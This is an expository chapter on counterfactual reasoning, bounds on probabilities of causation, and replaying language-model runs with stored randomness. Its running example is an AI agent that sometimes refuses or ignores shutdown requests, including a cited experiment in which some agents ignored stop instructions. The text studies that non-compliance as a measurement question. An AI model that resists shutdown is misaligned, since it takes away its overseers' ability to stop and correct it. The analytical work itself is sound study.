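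The theorem is therefore weak evidence about any particular engineered system, and the system's own compliance rates are more informative. In the shutdown experiment by Biyani and colleagues, some agents ignored the bare instruction to stop, and a few ignored the notice that the task had been cancelled. Because neither rate of ignoring was zero, the two rates do not determine how many of the agents that ignored the bare instruction would have stopped after the notice. Learned behaviour probably resembles this case more often than it resembles a hard-coded stop signal.

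Removing randomness from the software does not by itself make a system an exception. Suppose the die in the toy example always shows 8. The agent then complies on all routine work and refuses on all urgent work, whether or not the request includes a reason. If the testers do not record the kind of work, they find 50% compliance with each request, as both model A and model B predict. In the theorem, "deterministic" means that no unrecorded difference between runs affects the outcome, and few agents doing real tasks meet that standard.

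### Dawid's objection

If no experiment can distinguish model A from model B, one can reasonably ask whether the difference between them means anything. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician A. P. Dawid's *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000) as doubting the whole counterfactual layer. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Dawid's alternative defines causality through relations between decisions, observations and consequences, without referring to unobservable quantities. On this view, same-run counterfactuals are untestable, and people can make decisions without them. For instance, an operator choosing how to word the next shutdown request needs only the two compliance rates, which are the same in both models.

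Defenders of structural models answer that counterfactuals get their meaning from mechanisms, not from tests. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that once we accept that a structural causal model can represent a system, every counterfactual about that system has a definite value, even if nobody can find it out. The coin bet supports this view. Nobody can repeat that flip with a different guess, but anyone who knows the rules knows that the player who lost with heads would have won with tails, so evidence about the rules is indirect evidence for the counterfactual.

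This answer assumes that the background factors fix the outcome under both conditions. Wang and colleagues trace that assumption to the determinism of the mathematician Laplace, who thought randomness only reflected ignorance of hidden causes. They contrast it with causal diagrams, which can treat the relations between variables as inherently random. If an agent's response were inherently random, nothing about a run would fix what the agent would have done after a different request, and Dawid's doubt would be justified. The assumption is easier to defend for software that takes its random numbers from a generator, because someone could record those numbers.

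Bareinboim and colleagues describe a decision in which counterfactuals seem to matter, although they do not present it as a reply to Dawid. Patients choose between a human doctor and an AI physician. Among those who choose the AI, 90% survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the doctor. Yet about 89% would survive if everyone had the AI, and about 94% if everyone had the doctor. Patients inclined to choose the AI would do better with the doctor (98% survival), and those inclined to choose the doctor would do better with the AI (85%). The best policy is therefore to give all patients the treatment they would not have chosen, which by the model's figures raises survival to 95%.

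This example does not refute Dawid, because data can determine the counterfactuals it relies on. Researchers could ask patients which treatment they prefer, assign treatments at random and compare survival within each preference group. The example shows that the average effect on everyone can be a poor basis for policy, but the extra information comes from patients' stated preferences, not from untestable claims about individuals.

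Dawid's position is harder to defend for decisions about the past. Bareinboim and colleagues note that who or what is to blame for a patient's death after treatment may depend on whether the patient would have survived without it. Wang and colleagues point to a debate about whether legal decisions should rest on such counterfactuals or on the results of interventions. A court that asked only whether the treatment raises the death rate would avoid untestable claims, but it would never hold the treatment responsible, even if model B were true and every patient who died after taking it would otherwise have lived.

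## How far test results narrow the answer

Data that do not identify a quantity usually still rule out many of its values. For example, a developer may be able to show that giving a reason would have prevented at least two thirds of refusals, but not be able to work out the exact number. The values that fit the data and assumptions form a range between a lower and an upper bound. Each bound is sharp if some model that fits the data and assumptions reaches it. If both bounds are sharp, further analysis of the same data cannot narrow the range without another assumption.

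### Bounds from logs alone

Suppose a developer has only deployment logs and wants to know how often the agent would comply if every request came with a reason. Write z for giving a reason and y for compliance. In the runs where the operator gave a reason, setting z from outside changes nothing, so the agent complies in the same runs as in the logs. These make up a share P(y, z) of all runs. In the remaining runs, a share 1 − P(z), nobody saw how the agent responds to a reason. It might have complied in none of them or in all of them. Therefore

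P(y, z) ≤ P(y | do(z)) ≤ P(y, z) + 1 − P(z).

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives the same bounds in a slightly different form. The width of the range is 1 − P(z), the share of runs without a reason. If operators give a reason in 5% of all runs, and the agent gets a reason and complies in 4% of all runs, the range is 0.04 to 0.99. If those figures are 90% and 81%, the range is 0.81 to 0.91. Collecting more logs does not narrow either range, because the width depends on how often operators give reasons, not on the number of runs.

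In the toy logs, operators give reasons half the time. The bounds are 38% to 88% for compliance with a reason and 41% to 91% for compliance with a bare request (the true rates are 85% and 70%). The effect of a reason could therefore be anything from −53 to +47 percentage points. For a cause with two values, this range is always 100 points wide, because the widths of the two ranges add up to 100 points. It also always includes zero, since a model in which the reason has no effect can reproduce any logs. Logs alone therefore can't establish whether reasons help on average, although they can considerably narrow the possible results of making a common practice universal.

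### Same-run claims from experiments

Tian and Pearl define three probabilities of causation. Applied to the shutdown request, they are:

- The probability of necessity is the share of runs that complied after a reason in which the agent would have refused a bare request.
- The probability of sufficiency is the share of runs that refused a bare request in which the agent would have complied with a reason.
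- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of all runs in which the agent would comply with a reason and refuse without one, so that the reason makes the difference.

Suppose a randomised test finds 90% compliance with a reason and 70% without. Out of 100 typical runs, 90 would comply if given a reason and 70 would comply if not. Runs that would comply either way count towards both figures, so the runs that comply only with a reason must outnumber those that comply only without one by 20. Runs that comply only without a reason would refuse if given one, and only 10 runs would do that, so there are between 0 and 10 of them. Between 20 and 30 runs therefore comply only with a reason.

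| Runs out of 100 | Least backfiring | Most backfiring |
|---|---|---|
| Comply either way | 70 | 60 |
| Comply only with a reason | 20 | 30 |
| Comply only without a reason | 0 | 10 |
| Refuse either way | 10 | 0 |

In general, the share of runs in which the reason makes the difference is at least the compliance rate with a reason minus the compliance rate without one (or zero, if that is negative). It is at most the smaller of the compliance rate with a reason and the refusal rate without one.

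The test assigned requests at random, so the runs that got a bare request are typical of all runs, and the same counts give bounds for refusals. Thirty runs in 100 refuse a bare request, and a reason would have changed the response in 20 to 30 of them. The probability of sufficiency is therefore between 67% and 100%, and the probability of necessity is between 22% and 33% (20 to 30 out of 90).

The range of possible answers depends on how close the rates are to 0% or 100%. When both are 50%, as in models A and B, the probability of sufficiency can be anything from 0 to 1. The range is much narrower in the shutdown experiment by Biyani and colleagues, where 2.7% of runs ignored the bare instruction and 0.3% ignored the cancellation notice. Even if every run that ignored the notice would also have ignored the bare instruction, at least 89% of the runs that ignored the bare instruction (2.4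 of the 2.7 percentage points) would have stopped after the notice, leaving aside sampling error and rounding.

Lower bounds of this kind already have a use in court. Tian and Pearl show that if exposure is as good as random, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the rate of harm with the exposure divided by the rate without it. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees that the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. If 3% of customers lose data when an agent ignores a stop request and 1% when it obeys, at least two thirds of the losses after ignored requests would not have happened if the agent had obeyed. A low relative risk does not show that the exposure was probably unnecessary. In model B, the relative risk is exactly 1, yet every refusal depended on the request.

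### What logs add to an experiment

The bounds above on the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency apply to runs in the test. Runs in deployment may differ, because operators choose when to give a reason. Tian and Pearl show that for deployment runs, neither an experiment alone nor logs alone can limit either probability, but the two together often do.

In the toy example, the agent complied in 82% of the logged runs with a bare request and, by the earlier calculation, would have complied in 94% of them if given a reason. By the same counting as before, a reason would turn a refusal into compliance in 12% to 18% of these runs. The agent refused in 18% of them, so the probability of sufficiency is between 67% and 100%. The original model gives 67%, and the rival with two dice gives 83%. For runs where the operator gave a reason, the same steps put the probability of necessity between 24%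 and 55%.

Sometimes the range narrows to a single value. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug that may have killed a patient. In a trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it, which looks like weak evidence against the manufacturer. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose to take the drug. Of these, 0.2% die, compared with 2.8% of the others. The non-users who died make up 1.4% of all patients, and the trial shows that the same share would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users therefore account for all of those deaths, so no user would have died without the drug, and the drug killed every user who died.

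Tian and Pearl say they contrived these numbers, and the conclusion is sensitive to small changes in them. If the death rate without the drug were 1.5% instead of 1.4%, the lower bound on the probability of necessity would fall from 100% to zero. Bounds that depend on small differences need large samples, and *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) develops a method for calculating the size needed.

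Recording more about each run can also narrow the range without any new assumption. *Stratified Analysis of `Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) calculates bounds separately for each group of patients and then combines them. The same method applies to the earlier agent that complies on all routine work and refuses on all urgent work. Testers who ignore the kind of work can conclude only that the reason makes the difference in 0% to 50% of runs. If they record it, they find that the agent complies in 100% of routine runs and 0% of urgent runs whatever the request, so the range shrinks to 0%.

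### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the best-known assumption that reduces the range to a single value. Here it means that giving a reason doesn't turn compliance into refusal in any run. If the system complies in 90% of runs with a reason and 70% without one, then under this assumption the reason makes the difference in exactly 20% of runs. In the toy logs and experiment, the probability of sufficiency is two thirds under monotonicity.

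A test can refute this assumption by showing lower compliance with a reason than without one, either overall or on some recorded kind of work. Logs allow a stricter check. If no reason ever backfires, adding a reason to every bare request in the logs cannot lower compliance, and removing all the reasons cannot raise it. The compliance rate in the logs must therefore lie between the two experimental rates. The toy example passes this check, because the logged rate of 79% is between the experimental rates of 70% without a reason and 85% with one. It would have failed if compliance with a reason had been 75% in the experiment, even though reasons would still have raised compliance on average.

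Passing the check only weakly supports monotonicity. The rival model with two dice also passes, because it produces the same data, but reasons do backfire in that model. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) notes that once the rates satisfy the constraint, there is typically no further information to help decide whether monotonicity holds, and calls the assumption "perhaps overstrong".

It may be especially risky with language models to assume that a change in wording which helps on average never hurts. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes improves a model's performance on a question and sometimes lowers it, and that the direction is hard to predict. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), models did better on multiple-choice questions after rude prompts than after polite ones. These studies measured accuracy, not compliance with shutdown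 requests, but they still give reason to doubt the assumption.

### Weaker assumptions for random mechanisms

Monotonicity can fail even if a reason makes compliance more likely in every situation. On urgent work, the two-dice agent complies with 70% of requests that give a reason and 50% of those that do not, with a separate roll for each. In 15% of urgent runs (0.5 × 0.3), it would therefore comply with the bare request but refuse the same request with a reason. How an actual language model behaves depends on how it uses its random numbers. Some methods, such as the Gumbel-max sampler, can apply the same random numbers to both prompts.

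In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study mechanisms that remain random even when all background factors are fixed. In their models, the responses to the two requests are independent draws given the background. Monotonicity then requires that in every background state the agent either is certain to comply when given a reason or is certain to refuse when given none. Watson and Beckers propose a weaker assumption, stochastic monotonicity, under which a reason never lowers the probability of compliance in any background state. The two-dice agent satisfies this weaker assumption. The next table applies their results to a randomised test with rates of 90% and 70%.

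| Assumption | Reason makes the difference | Reason backfires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% to 30% | 0% to 10% |
| Stochastic monotonicity | 20% to 29% | 0% to 9% |
| Independent draws, and no hidden differences between runs | 27% | 7% |
| Monotonicity | 20% | 0% |

Watson and Beckers prove that, without a further assumption, random mechanisms allow the same range of answers as deterministic ones. The third row gives a single value, 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, because its assumption makes the two responses independent. Monotonicity gives a different exact answer from the same data, so an exact answer is not evidence that the assumption behind it is right.

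Narrowing the range slightly can be enough to settle a decision. Watson and Beckers consider a drug trial in which 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without. A doctor will treat only if the share of patients who benefit is more than three times the share who are harmed, meaning they would recover only without treatment. The share who benefit exceeds the share harmed by 28 points, so the doctor will treat only if less than 14% are harmed. Based on the trial alone, the share harmed could be as high as 21%. Adding logs from an invented observational study lowers this limit to 16%, and assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers it to 11.5%, which is low enough to justify treatment.

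Dawid and his fellow statistician Stephen Senn argue against such rules, partly because the data don't determine benefit and harm. Watson and Beckers answer that the doctor needs only an upper limit on harm. In an example that Dawid and Senn use to show that harm is not identifiable, the bounds justify treatment under the same rule without any added assumption.

Other assumptions can narrow the range much further, such as assuming that no hidden state makes any response, or the choice of treatment, nearly certain. Watson and Beckers built a model from census data on education and income, then hid people's ages. When they used the correct limit on how close the probabilities come to certainty, the width of the range for the probability of necessity shrank from 0.34 to 0.07. But they knew the correct limit only because they had built the model. If an analyst assumes a wrong limit, the true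 value may lie outside the calculated range, and the analyst may be unable to tell from the data.

### Recovering the background factors from the outcome

Suppose testers measure how many seconds the agent takes to stop, which gives more information than whether it stops. If each value of the background factor leads to a different stopping time for a given request, then anyone who knows the mechanism can infer the background factor from the time and calculate what the time would have been under a different request. Such a mechanism is called invertible, or bijective.

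Invertibility is not enough to identify a counterfactual if the mechanism is unknown. Models A and B are both invertible, since the request and the outcome together reveal how the hidden coin landed, but they predict different outcomes for every same-run counterfactual. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives an example with medical doses that also works for stopping times. Suppose the times follow a symmetric bell curve centred on 40 seconds after a bare request, and a curve of the same shape centred on 30 seconds after a request with a reason. A run that took 46 seconds after a bare request would have taken 36 with a reason if the background factor adds to the average, or 24 if a reason reverses the factor's effect. Both models are invertible and predict the same two curves.

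*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives the missing condition, which is that all invertible models that fit the data must recover the same background factor, apart from a relabelling that does not depend on the causes of the outcome. In the stopping-time example, switching from one model to the other leaves the background factor unchanged after a bare request but flips its sign after a reason. The relabelling depends on the request, so their counterfactual predictions differ. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) proves that a relabelling independent of the causes exists exactly when the models' background factors correspond one to one in a way that preserves every outcome.

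One way to meet the condition is to assume that a higher value of the background factor always means a later stop, whatever the request. Runs then keep their rank, so a run slower than 73% of others after a bare request would also have been slower than 73% after a request with a reason. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) establishes identifiability for three common causal structures with hidden confounding, and *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the idea of preserved rank to outcomes with several components. For an agent, the assumption is plausible if a heavy workload causes the slow runs. It is less plausible if the agent stops late after a bare request because it doubts the request is genuine, since a reason might remove that doubt and make those runs the fastest.

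### Counterfactuals as declared choices

De Lara draws a more radical conclusion from the stopping-time problem. If no experiment can test the link between a run's outcomes in two different worlds, analysts should choose that link openly and keep it separate from what they have learned from data. In his *counterfactual models*, the analyst first fits the distribution of outcomes under each intervention, then specifies how outcomes in different worlds are related. The specification might preserve ranks, reverse them or make the outcomes only partly correlated. The analyst can change it without changing any experimental prediction, which is hard to do by editing the equations of a structural causal model directly.

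A transport map links each outcome in one world to a single outcome in the other. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) use such maps to assess whether an algorithm treats people fairly when nobody knows the true causal model, for instance by pairing each woman in a dataset with a male counterpart. They favour optimal transport, which pairs people to minimise the total squared distance between them. Under some assumptions, which cover linear models with additive noise, this gives the same counterfactuals as the causal model.

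"Preserve the ranks" is ambiguous when testers measure more than one outcome. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) compares three ways of preserving ranks that coincide for a single number but generally differ for several. If testers measure both how long an agent takes to stop and how many files it leaves unsaved, they have to decide which run has "the same rank" on both measures together, and the answer depends on the method they use.

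Declaring the choice of link makes an analysis easier to criticise, and it suits cases where people need an agreed standard, as with fairness. It does not help establish what an agent would have done on a particular occasion. An investigator who relies on a rank-preserving link to blame an operator's curt wording has assumed the answer. For such questions, reporting how far the answer varies across all the links that fit the test results is more informative.

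### Computing the range in larger models

In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove a single formula that gives sharp bounds from logs and experiments for one cause and one effect, each with any number of values. An agent's run has many more variables, such as the tools it calls, so the analyst usually has to search all the models that fit the data for the lowest and highest answers.

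Although the background factors could take infinitely many values, Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) prove in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* that a finite number is enough, provided the observed variables have finitely many values. Two background settings need to be counted separately only if some variable responds differently to its causes under one than under the other. In the shutdown example, this leaves the eight types of run counted earlier. The same reasoning works for any causal diagram.

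The unknowns are the proportions of the types. Each log or experiment adds equations that these proportions must satisfy, and a computer finds the smallest and largest values of the counterfactual that the equations allow. With eight types this is a linear program, a standard problem that is easy to solve. If the diagram contains several independent background factors, their probabilities multiply, and the problem becomes a polynomial program, which is harder to solve. Zhang and colleagues prove that its solutions are sharp bounds.

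The computation needed to find the bounds grows quickly with the number of causes. If compliance depends on five yes-or-no causes, it could respond to them in 2^32, or about four billion, ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore also provide a method that approximates the bounds by random sampling. If an agent takes free text as input, analysts would first have to group the inputs into a few categories, and the bounds would hold only for questions posed in those categories.

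### Choosing the next experiment

The same calculation can show in advance which experiment is worth running. Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, measure an experiment by how much it is guaranteed to narrow the range, whatever its result. Their example has one cause and one effect, which here can be whether the shutdown request comes with a reason and whether the agent complies. Suppose that, of all logged runs, the agent gets a reason and complies in 20%, gets a reason and refuses in 10%, gets a bare request and complies in 30%, and gets a bare request and refuses in 40%.

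A reason can make the difference only in runs where the agent complied after a reason or refused a bare request, so the logs limit the share of such runs to between 0 and 0.6. Testing either kind of request narrows this range to a width of at most 0.5, and testing both narrows it to at most 0.4. Some results would narrow it further. If a test of requests with a reason found only 20% compliance, the width would fall to 0.2.

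Finding the best set of experiments for a given budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even a diagram with seven yes-or-no variables allows 16,384 candidate experiments of the basic kind. Maringgele and Etesami give two rules that identify experiments with no guaranteed benefit, using only the diagram and the question. On random diagrams and eleven standard ones, the rules eliminated 50% to 88% of the candidates on average.

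Their method treats assumptions such as monotonicity as candidates alongside tests, each with a cost that the analyst sets. The analyst can then compare the value of an assumption with that of a test. This comparison can mislead if the analyst sets low costs for assumptions, because a false assumption may produce a range that excludes the true value, whereas a well-run experiment narrows the range around it.

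### Certifying that the remaining models agree

Testers can also continue until the remaining models agree on everything that matters. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start from a set of candidate models that all explain an observed case. Their procedure finds an intervention on which two candidates disagree, carries it out on the real system and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost. If the true model was among the original candidates, all the remaining ones agree with it on every such intervention, including those that nobody carried out. This holds even if several candidates remain and nobody knows which is correct.

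Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that read three handwritten digits, in data where the colour of the ink matched the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when a single digit was edited so that its shape and colour no longer matched, the networks' answers disagreed with its shape in 26% of cases. More data of the original kind could not have revealed this. Certifying whether a network relied on shape or colour took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

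Testers can use the edits to answer questions about one case because they can show the same network the same image again with a single change. The guarantee also depends entirely on the list of candidates. If the results contradict every candidate, the procedure reports that the true model was missing, but a wrong list does not always lead to a contradiction. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, and for these the procedure could issue invalid certificates without warning. Twenty additional random interventions refuted 69% of the certificates that covered interventions on that unit.

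## Re-running a model with the same randomness

Khanzadeh and colleagues could test one case repeatedly because an image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. This is impossible with patients, and language models fall in between. They usually generate words partly at random, so a second run tends to go differently. But the random numbers come from a program, and a developer who has stored them can reuse them.

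Replay means running a copy of a system from the same state with the same random numbers and one thing changed. The developer then sees both potential responses for the same unit, one in the original run and the other in the replay. In the toy example of the shutdown request, the agent refuses a bare request in 90 of 1,000 runs. The developer could not tell from logs and tests whether a reason would have prevented two thirds of these refusals or five sixths, but can find out by replaying the 90 runs with a reason added. If the agent complies in 60 of the replays, it uses the same die roll whichever request arrives. If it complies in 75, it uses a separate die for each kind of request.

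### What has to stay the same

A replay shows what would have happened in the same run only if it reproduces everything that affected the original, apart from the change and its consequences. The weights must be identical, but a provider may have updated them without changing the model's name. The context, which is all the text the model receives, must also match, including hidden instructions, tool descriptions and the date. So must the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible words.

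A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, which then produces a fixed sequence. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out that reusing the seed does not reproduce the same randomness if the replay starts partway through the output. The generator would restart its sequence, so the fortieth word might get the random numbers originally used for the first. The researchers instead store the generator's state at every step. In PyTorch, a common software library, this takes 16 integers per step, far less than storing a random number for every word the model could have picked.

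Agents also act on an environment. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a run with two alternating equations. One computes the agent's action from the current state and some background factors, and the other computes the next state from the current state, the action and its own background factors. A replay has to hold both sets of background factors fixed. Playing back the recorded tool outputs is not enough, because the agent may now run a command that it didn't run originally, for which there is no recorded output. The developer needs a snapshot of the whole environment, including the files and the database, and control over chance events such as network failures.

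Finally, the arithmetic has to match. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the last digits of a sum. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6 if the computer adds the last two numbers first, and to 0.6000000000000001 if it starts with the first two. The processors that run language models split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost tied words the model picks, and a different word changes the context for all the later ones.

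Developers can check for such problems by replaying runs with nothing changed. If these control replays do not reproduce the original text, a difference between an altered replay and the original may come from rounding or something else the developer failed to hold fixed.

### Replay and resampling

Resampling means running a copy from the same state with fresh random numbers. Suppose that in the toy example, the agent refused a bare request on Tuesday, when the work was urgent and the die roll was 8. On urgent work, the agent complies with a bare request if the roll is at most 5, and with a request that gives a reason if the roll is at most 7.

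| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Fresh runs with a reason, on all kinds of work | Complies in 85% |
| Resampling Tuesday's run with a reason | Complies in 70% |
| Replaying Tuesday's run with a reason | Refuses |

Resampling keeps Tuesday's work but draws new randomness, so it answers an interventional question about runs that start in the same situation. An operator who resampled would find that giving a reason raises compliance from 50% to 70% in that situation, and might well blame the missing reason for the refusal. Replaying Tuesday's run with the reason added and the same randomness shows that the agent would have refused anyway.

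Resampling still shows how likely the agent was to refuse, which a single replay cannot show. If the agent refuses a bare request in 50% of resampled runs, Tuesday's refusal was partly due to chance, whereas a rate of 99% means the situation made a refusal almost inevitable.

### How a language model picks a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the neural network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate piece of software, the sampler, picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

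Chatzi and colleagues represent text generation as a structural causal model with two equations per step. The first computes the next-token probabilities from the text so far, and the second computes the next token from those probabilities and the sampler's noise. The model's weights determine the first equation but not the second. Many combinations of sampling rule and noise give the same probabilities but can produce different text when someone changes an earlier word and reuses the noise.

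Greedy decoding avoids the problem by always picking the most probable token. The context then determines the output, as long as the arithmetic is the same, so replay and resampling give the same result. But developers often prefer random sampling, and Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform worse when decoding is deterministic.

Greedy decoding cannot explain a run that used random sampling. Suppose the possible tokens were A (probability 0.5), B (0.3) and C (0.2), and the sampler picked B. A developer then changes the prompt, and the probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Greedy decoding would pick A before the change and C after it, so it does not reproduce even the original choice of B. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) makes this criticism of much research on the inner workings of language models, in which researchers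 modify a model and then decode greedily.

### Two samplers with the same probabilities

Whether the sampler would still have picked B depends on how it uses its noise. One standard method, inverse-transform sampling, divides a line from 0 to 1 into a segment for each token, as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random point. With the order A, B, C, the segment for B originally runs from 0.5 to 0.8, so the random point must lie there for the sampler to have picked B. After the change, B runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and C from 0.6 to 1. With the same point, the sampler picks B again if the point lies between 0.5 and 0.6, a third of the original segment, and picks C otherwise.

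Another method, the Gumbel-max sampler, gives each token its own random number g, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It then picks the token with the highest score log p + g, where p is the token's probability. Suppose g is 0.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.6 for C. The original scores are −0.59, −0.20 and −1.01, so the sampler picks B. After the change, the scores are −1.10, −0.20 and −0.32, so it picks B again. If g had been 0.9 for C, the sampler would still have picked B originally, but after the change it would have picked C, with a score of −0.02.

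We can calculate the overall chance that B stays because, with Gumbel noise, each token wins in proportion to its probability. To win both times, B has to beat each rival at that rival's best odds. Against B, A's best odds are the original 5 to 3, and C's are 4 to 3, after the change. B therefore wins both times as often as it would win a single contest in which A, B and C have weights of 5, 3 and 4, which is 3/12, or 25% of the time. B wins the original contest 30% of the time, so the chance that it stays, given that it won originally, is 0.25/0.30, or 5/6.

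| After the change, given that the sampler first picked B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Inverse-transform in the order A, B, C, same noise | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Inverse-transform in the order B, A, C, same noise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either method, fresh noise | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

All the samplers in the table pick A, B and C with the same frequencies as one another, both before and after the change, so no test of the model's outputs can distinguish them. Even the order in which the software lists its vocabulary changes the chance that B stays. If nothing is known about the sampler, that chance can be anything from 0 to 1.

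### Counterfactual stability

The Gumbel-max sampler was an established tool before anyone used it for counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag (2019) turned it into a causal model in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They wanted to find patients who would probably have fared very differently if an AI system had chosen their treatment, so that doctors could review those cases. When an outcome has only two possible values, assuming monotonicity is enough to identify such counterfactuals, but they knew of no similar condition for outcomes with more than two.

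One example of the difficulty has four possible patient states. Their probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the actual treatment, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under the alternative. A patient ended up in state 2 under the actual treatment. Inverse-transform sampling with the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 implies that the alternative would certainly have put this patient in state 3. That is odd, because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 equally likely. If the last two states in the order are swapped, the method implies that the patient would certainly have ended up in state 4 instead.

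Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude such results. Under this condition, a change may switch the outcome from one value to another only if it multiplies the new value's probability by a larger factor than the old value's. In the example with three tokens, the factors are 0.6 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so the outcome may switch from B to C but not from B to A. They prove that the Gumbel-max sampler always satisfies the condition, and that the condition implies monotonicity when there are only two possible outcomes.

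In the three-token example, stability raises the minimum probability that B stays from 0 to 1/3 but leaves the maximum at 1, so it narrows the answer without determining it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore add an assumption from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's theory of how people choose between options. Under this assumption, the sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. They prove that with more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise then reproduces the model's probabilities. They justify the assumption mainly by its simplicity and its long use in research on decisions, and they accept that other stable mechanisms exist.

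The developer of a deployed agent can read the sampler's code to see which mechanism it uses, so nobody needs to argue about which is most natural. If the sampler uses inverse-transform sampling, a counterfactual based on Gumbel noise describes a different agent.

Suppose the toy agent answers with a single token, "yes" or "no", and uses a Gumbel-max sampler. Adding a reason raises the probability of "yes" on both urgent and routine work, so with this sampler it never turns a "yes" into a "no" on the same work. A reason would have prevented two thirds of refusals, as with the single die. In longer answers, adding a reason can still turn a "yes" into a "no", because it may change an early word in the agent's reasoning, and the new word may lead to a refusal that the original text would have avoided.

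### Replaying text

Chatzi and colleagues tried replay on two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They had Llama write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island but loses everything she loves. They then renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words with fresh noise, but with the original noise it stayed the same for several lines, until the captain reached the island. The replayed version then ended happily, with the return of her lost love.

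A larger test used answers to 2,000 questions, with one random word or word fragment replaced in each, once in the first half and once in the second. For both models and across a range of settings, text regenerated with the original noise was closer to the original answer than text regenerated with fresh noise. Reusing the noise also kept the text closer under inverse-transform sampling, but not as close as under Gumbel-max.

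Replay can reveal effects on individuals that a comparison of groups would miss. In fictional census records from Llama, men and women had the same median income. Chatzi and colleagues changed the sex in each record and regenerated the later entries with the original noise. Most men would have had the same or lower incomes if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or higher incomes if they had been men. An experiment with fresh noise could also have detected an average effect of sex on income, but it could not have shown which records the change affected.

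Ravfogel and colleagues change the model instead of the text, asking how a given sentence would have read if a modified version of the model had written it. Their method also works when nobody stored the noise, because it infers the noise from the sentence. At each step, it draws a score for the token that appeared and lower scores for all the others, then subtracts the model's contribution from each. The result is a random draw from all the noise that could have produced the sentence, so repeating the procedure can give a different counterfactual, while stored noise gives only one. In the three-token example, if we know only that the sampler picked B, the probability that it would still have picked B after the change is 5/6. With the stored noise, we can determine whether it would have.

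They used the method to look for side effects of techniques that should change only one aspect of a model. One technique edited the model GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Another made a model more truthful by shifting its internal activations. For each modified model, they took 500 passages that the original model had written from the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences. Most had nothing to do with the modification, so a precise technique should have left them almost unchanged. Edits to a single fact changed the text least, but still by 10% to 15%, measured by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. On 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, the edited model moved the museum to Rome in only 54.6% of them. It also changed other details, and in one sentence it replaced the museum's founder, Bernard le Gendre in 1308, with Pope Hadrian in 1108.

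These distances overstate how much the techniques change the model. Ravfogel and colleagues note that small differences in word choice accumulate quickly because every later token depends on them. Replays of agents have the same problem. Once two runs have diverged, the noise for the two-hundredth token applies to a different sentence in each, so the replay increasingly resembles a new run with fresh randomness.

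Trivial edits can therefore change the outcome. Chatzi and colleagues found that deleting "trusty" from the first sentence of the captain's story changed only the final words, but replacing "sea" with "blue" gave the story a happy ending. If adding a reason to the request turns Tuesday's refusal into compliance on replay, the investigator should also replay the run with a few irrelevant additions of similar length. If the model complies with these too, the content of the reason probably did not matter.

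### Replaying decisions instead of words

Pona and colleagues argue that noise attached to tokens is the wrong thing to hold fixed for an agent. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes the token "2" more likely, so the cautious choice with the bear becomes evidence that the agent would have chosen recklessly with the lion. Similarly, if a shutdown test numbers its options and the replay lists them in a different order, the shared noise favours the same number even when that number stands for a different decision.

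Their alternative adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious. It infers the background factors behind that meaning, carries them over to the new situation, and then picks an action that fits. This needs only samples from the model, whereas replaying tokens needs access to its internals, which outside testers of commercial models often lack.

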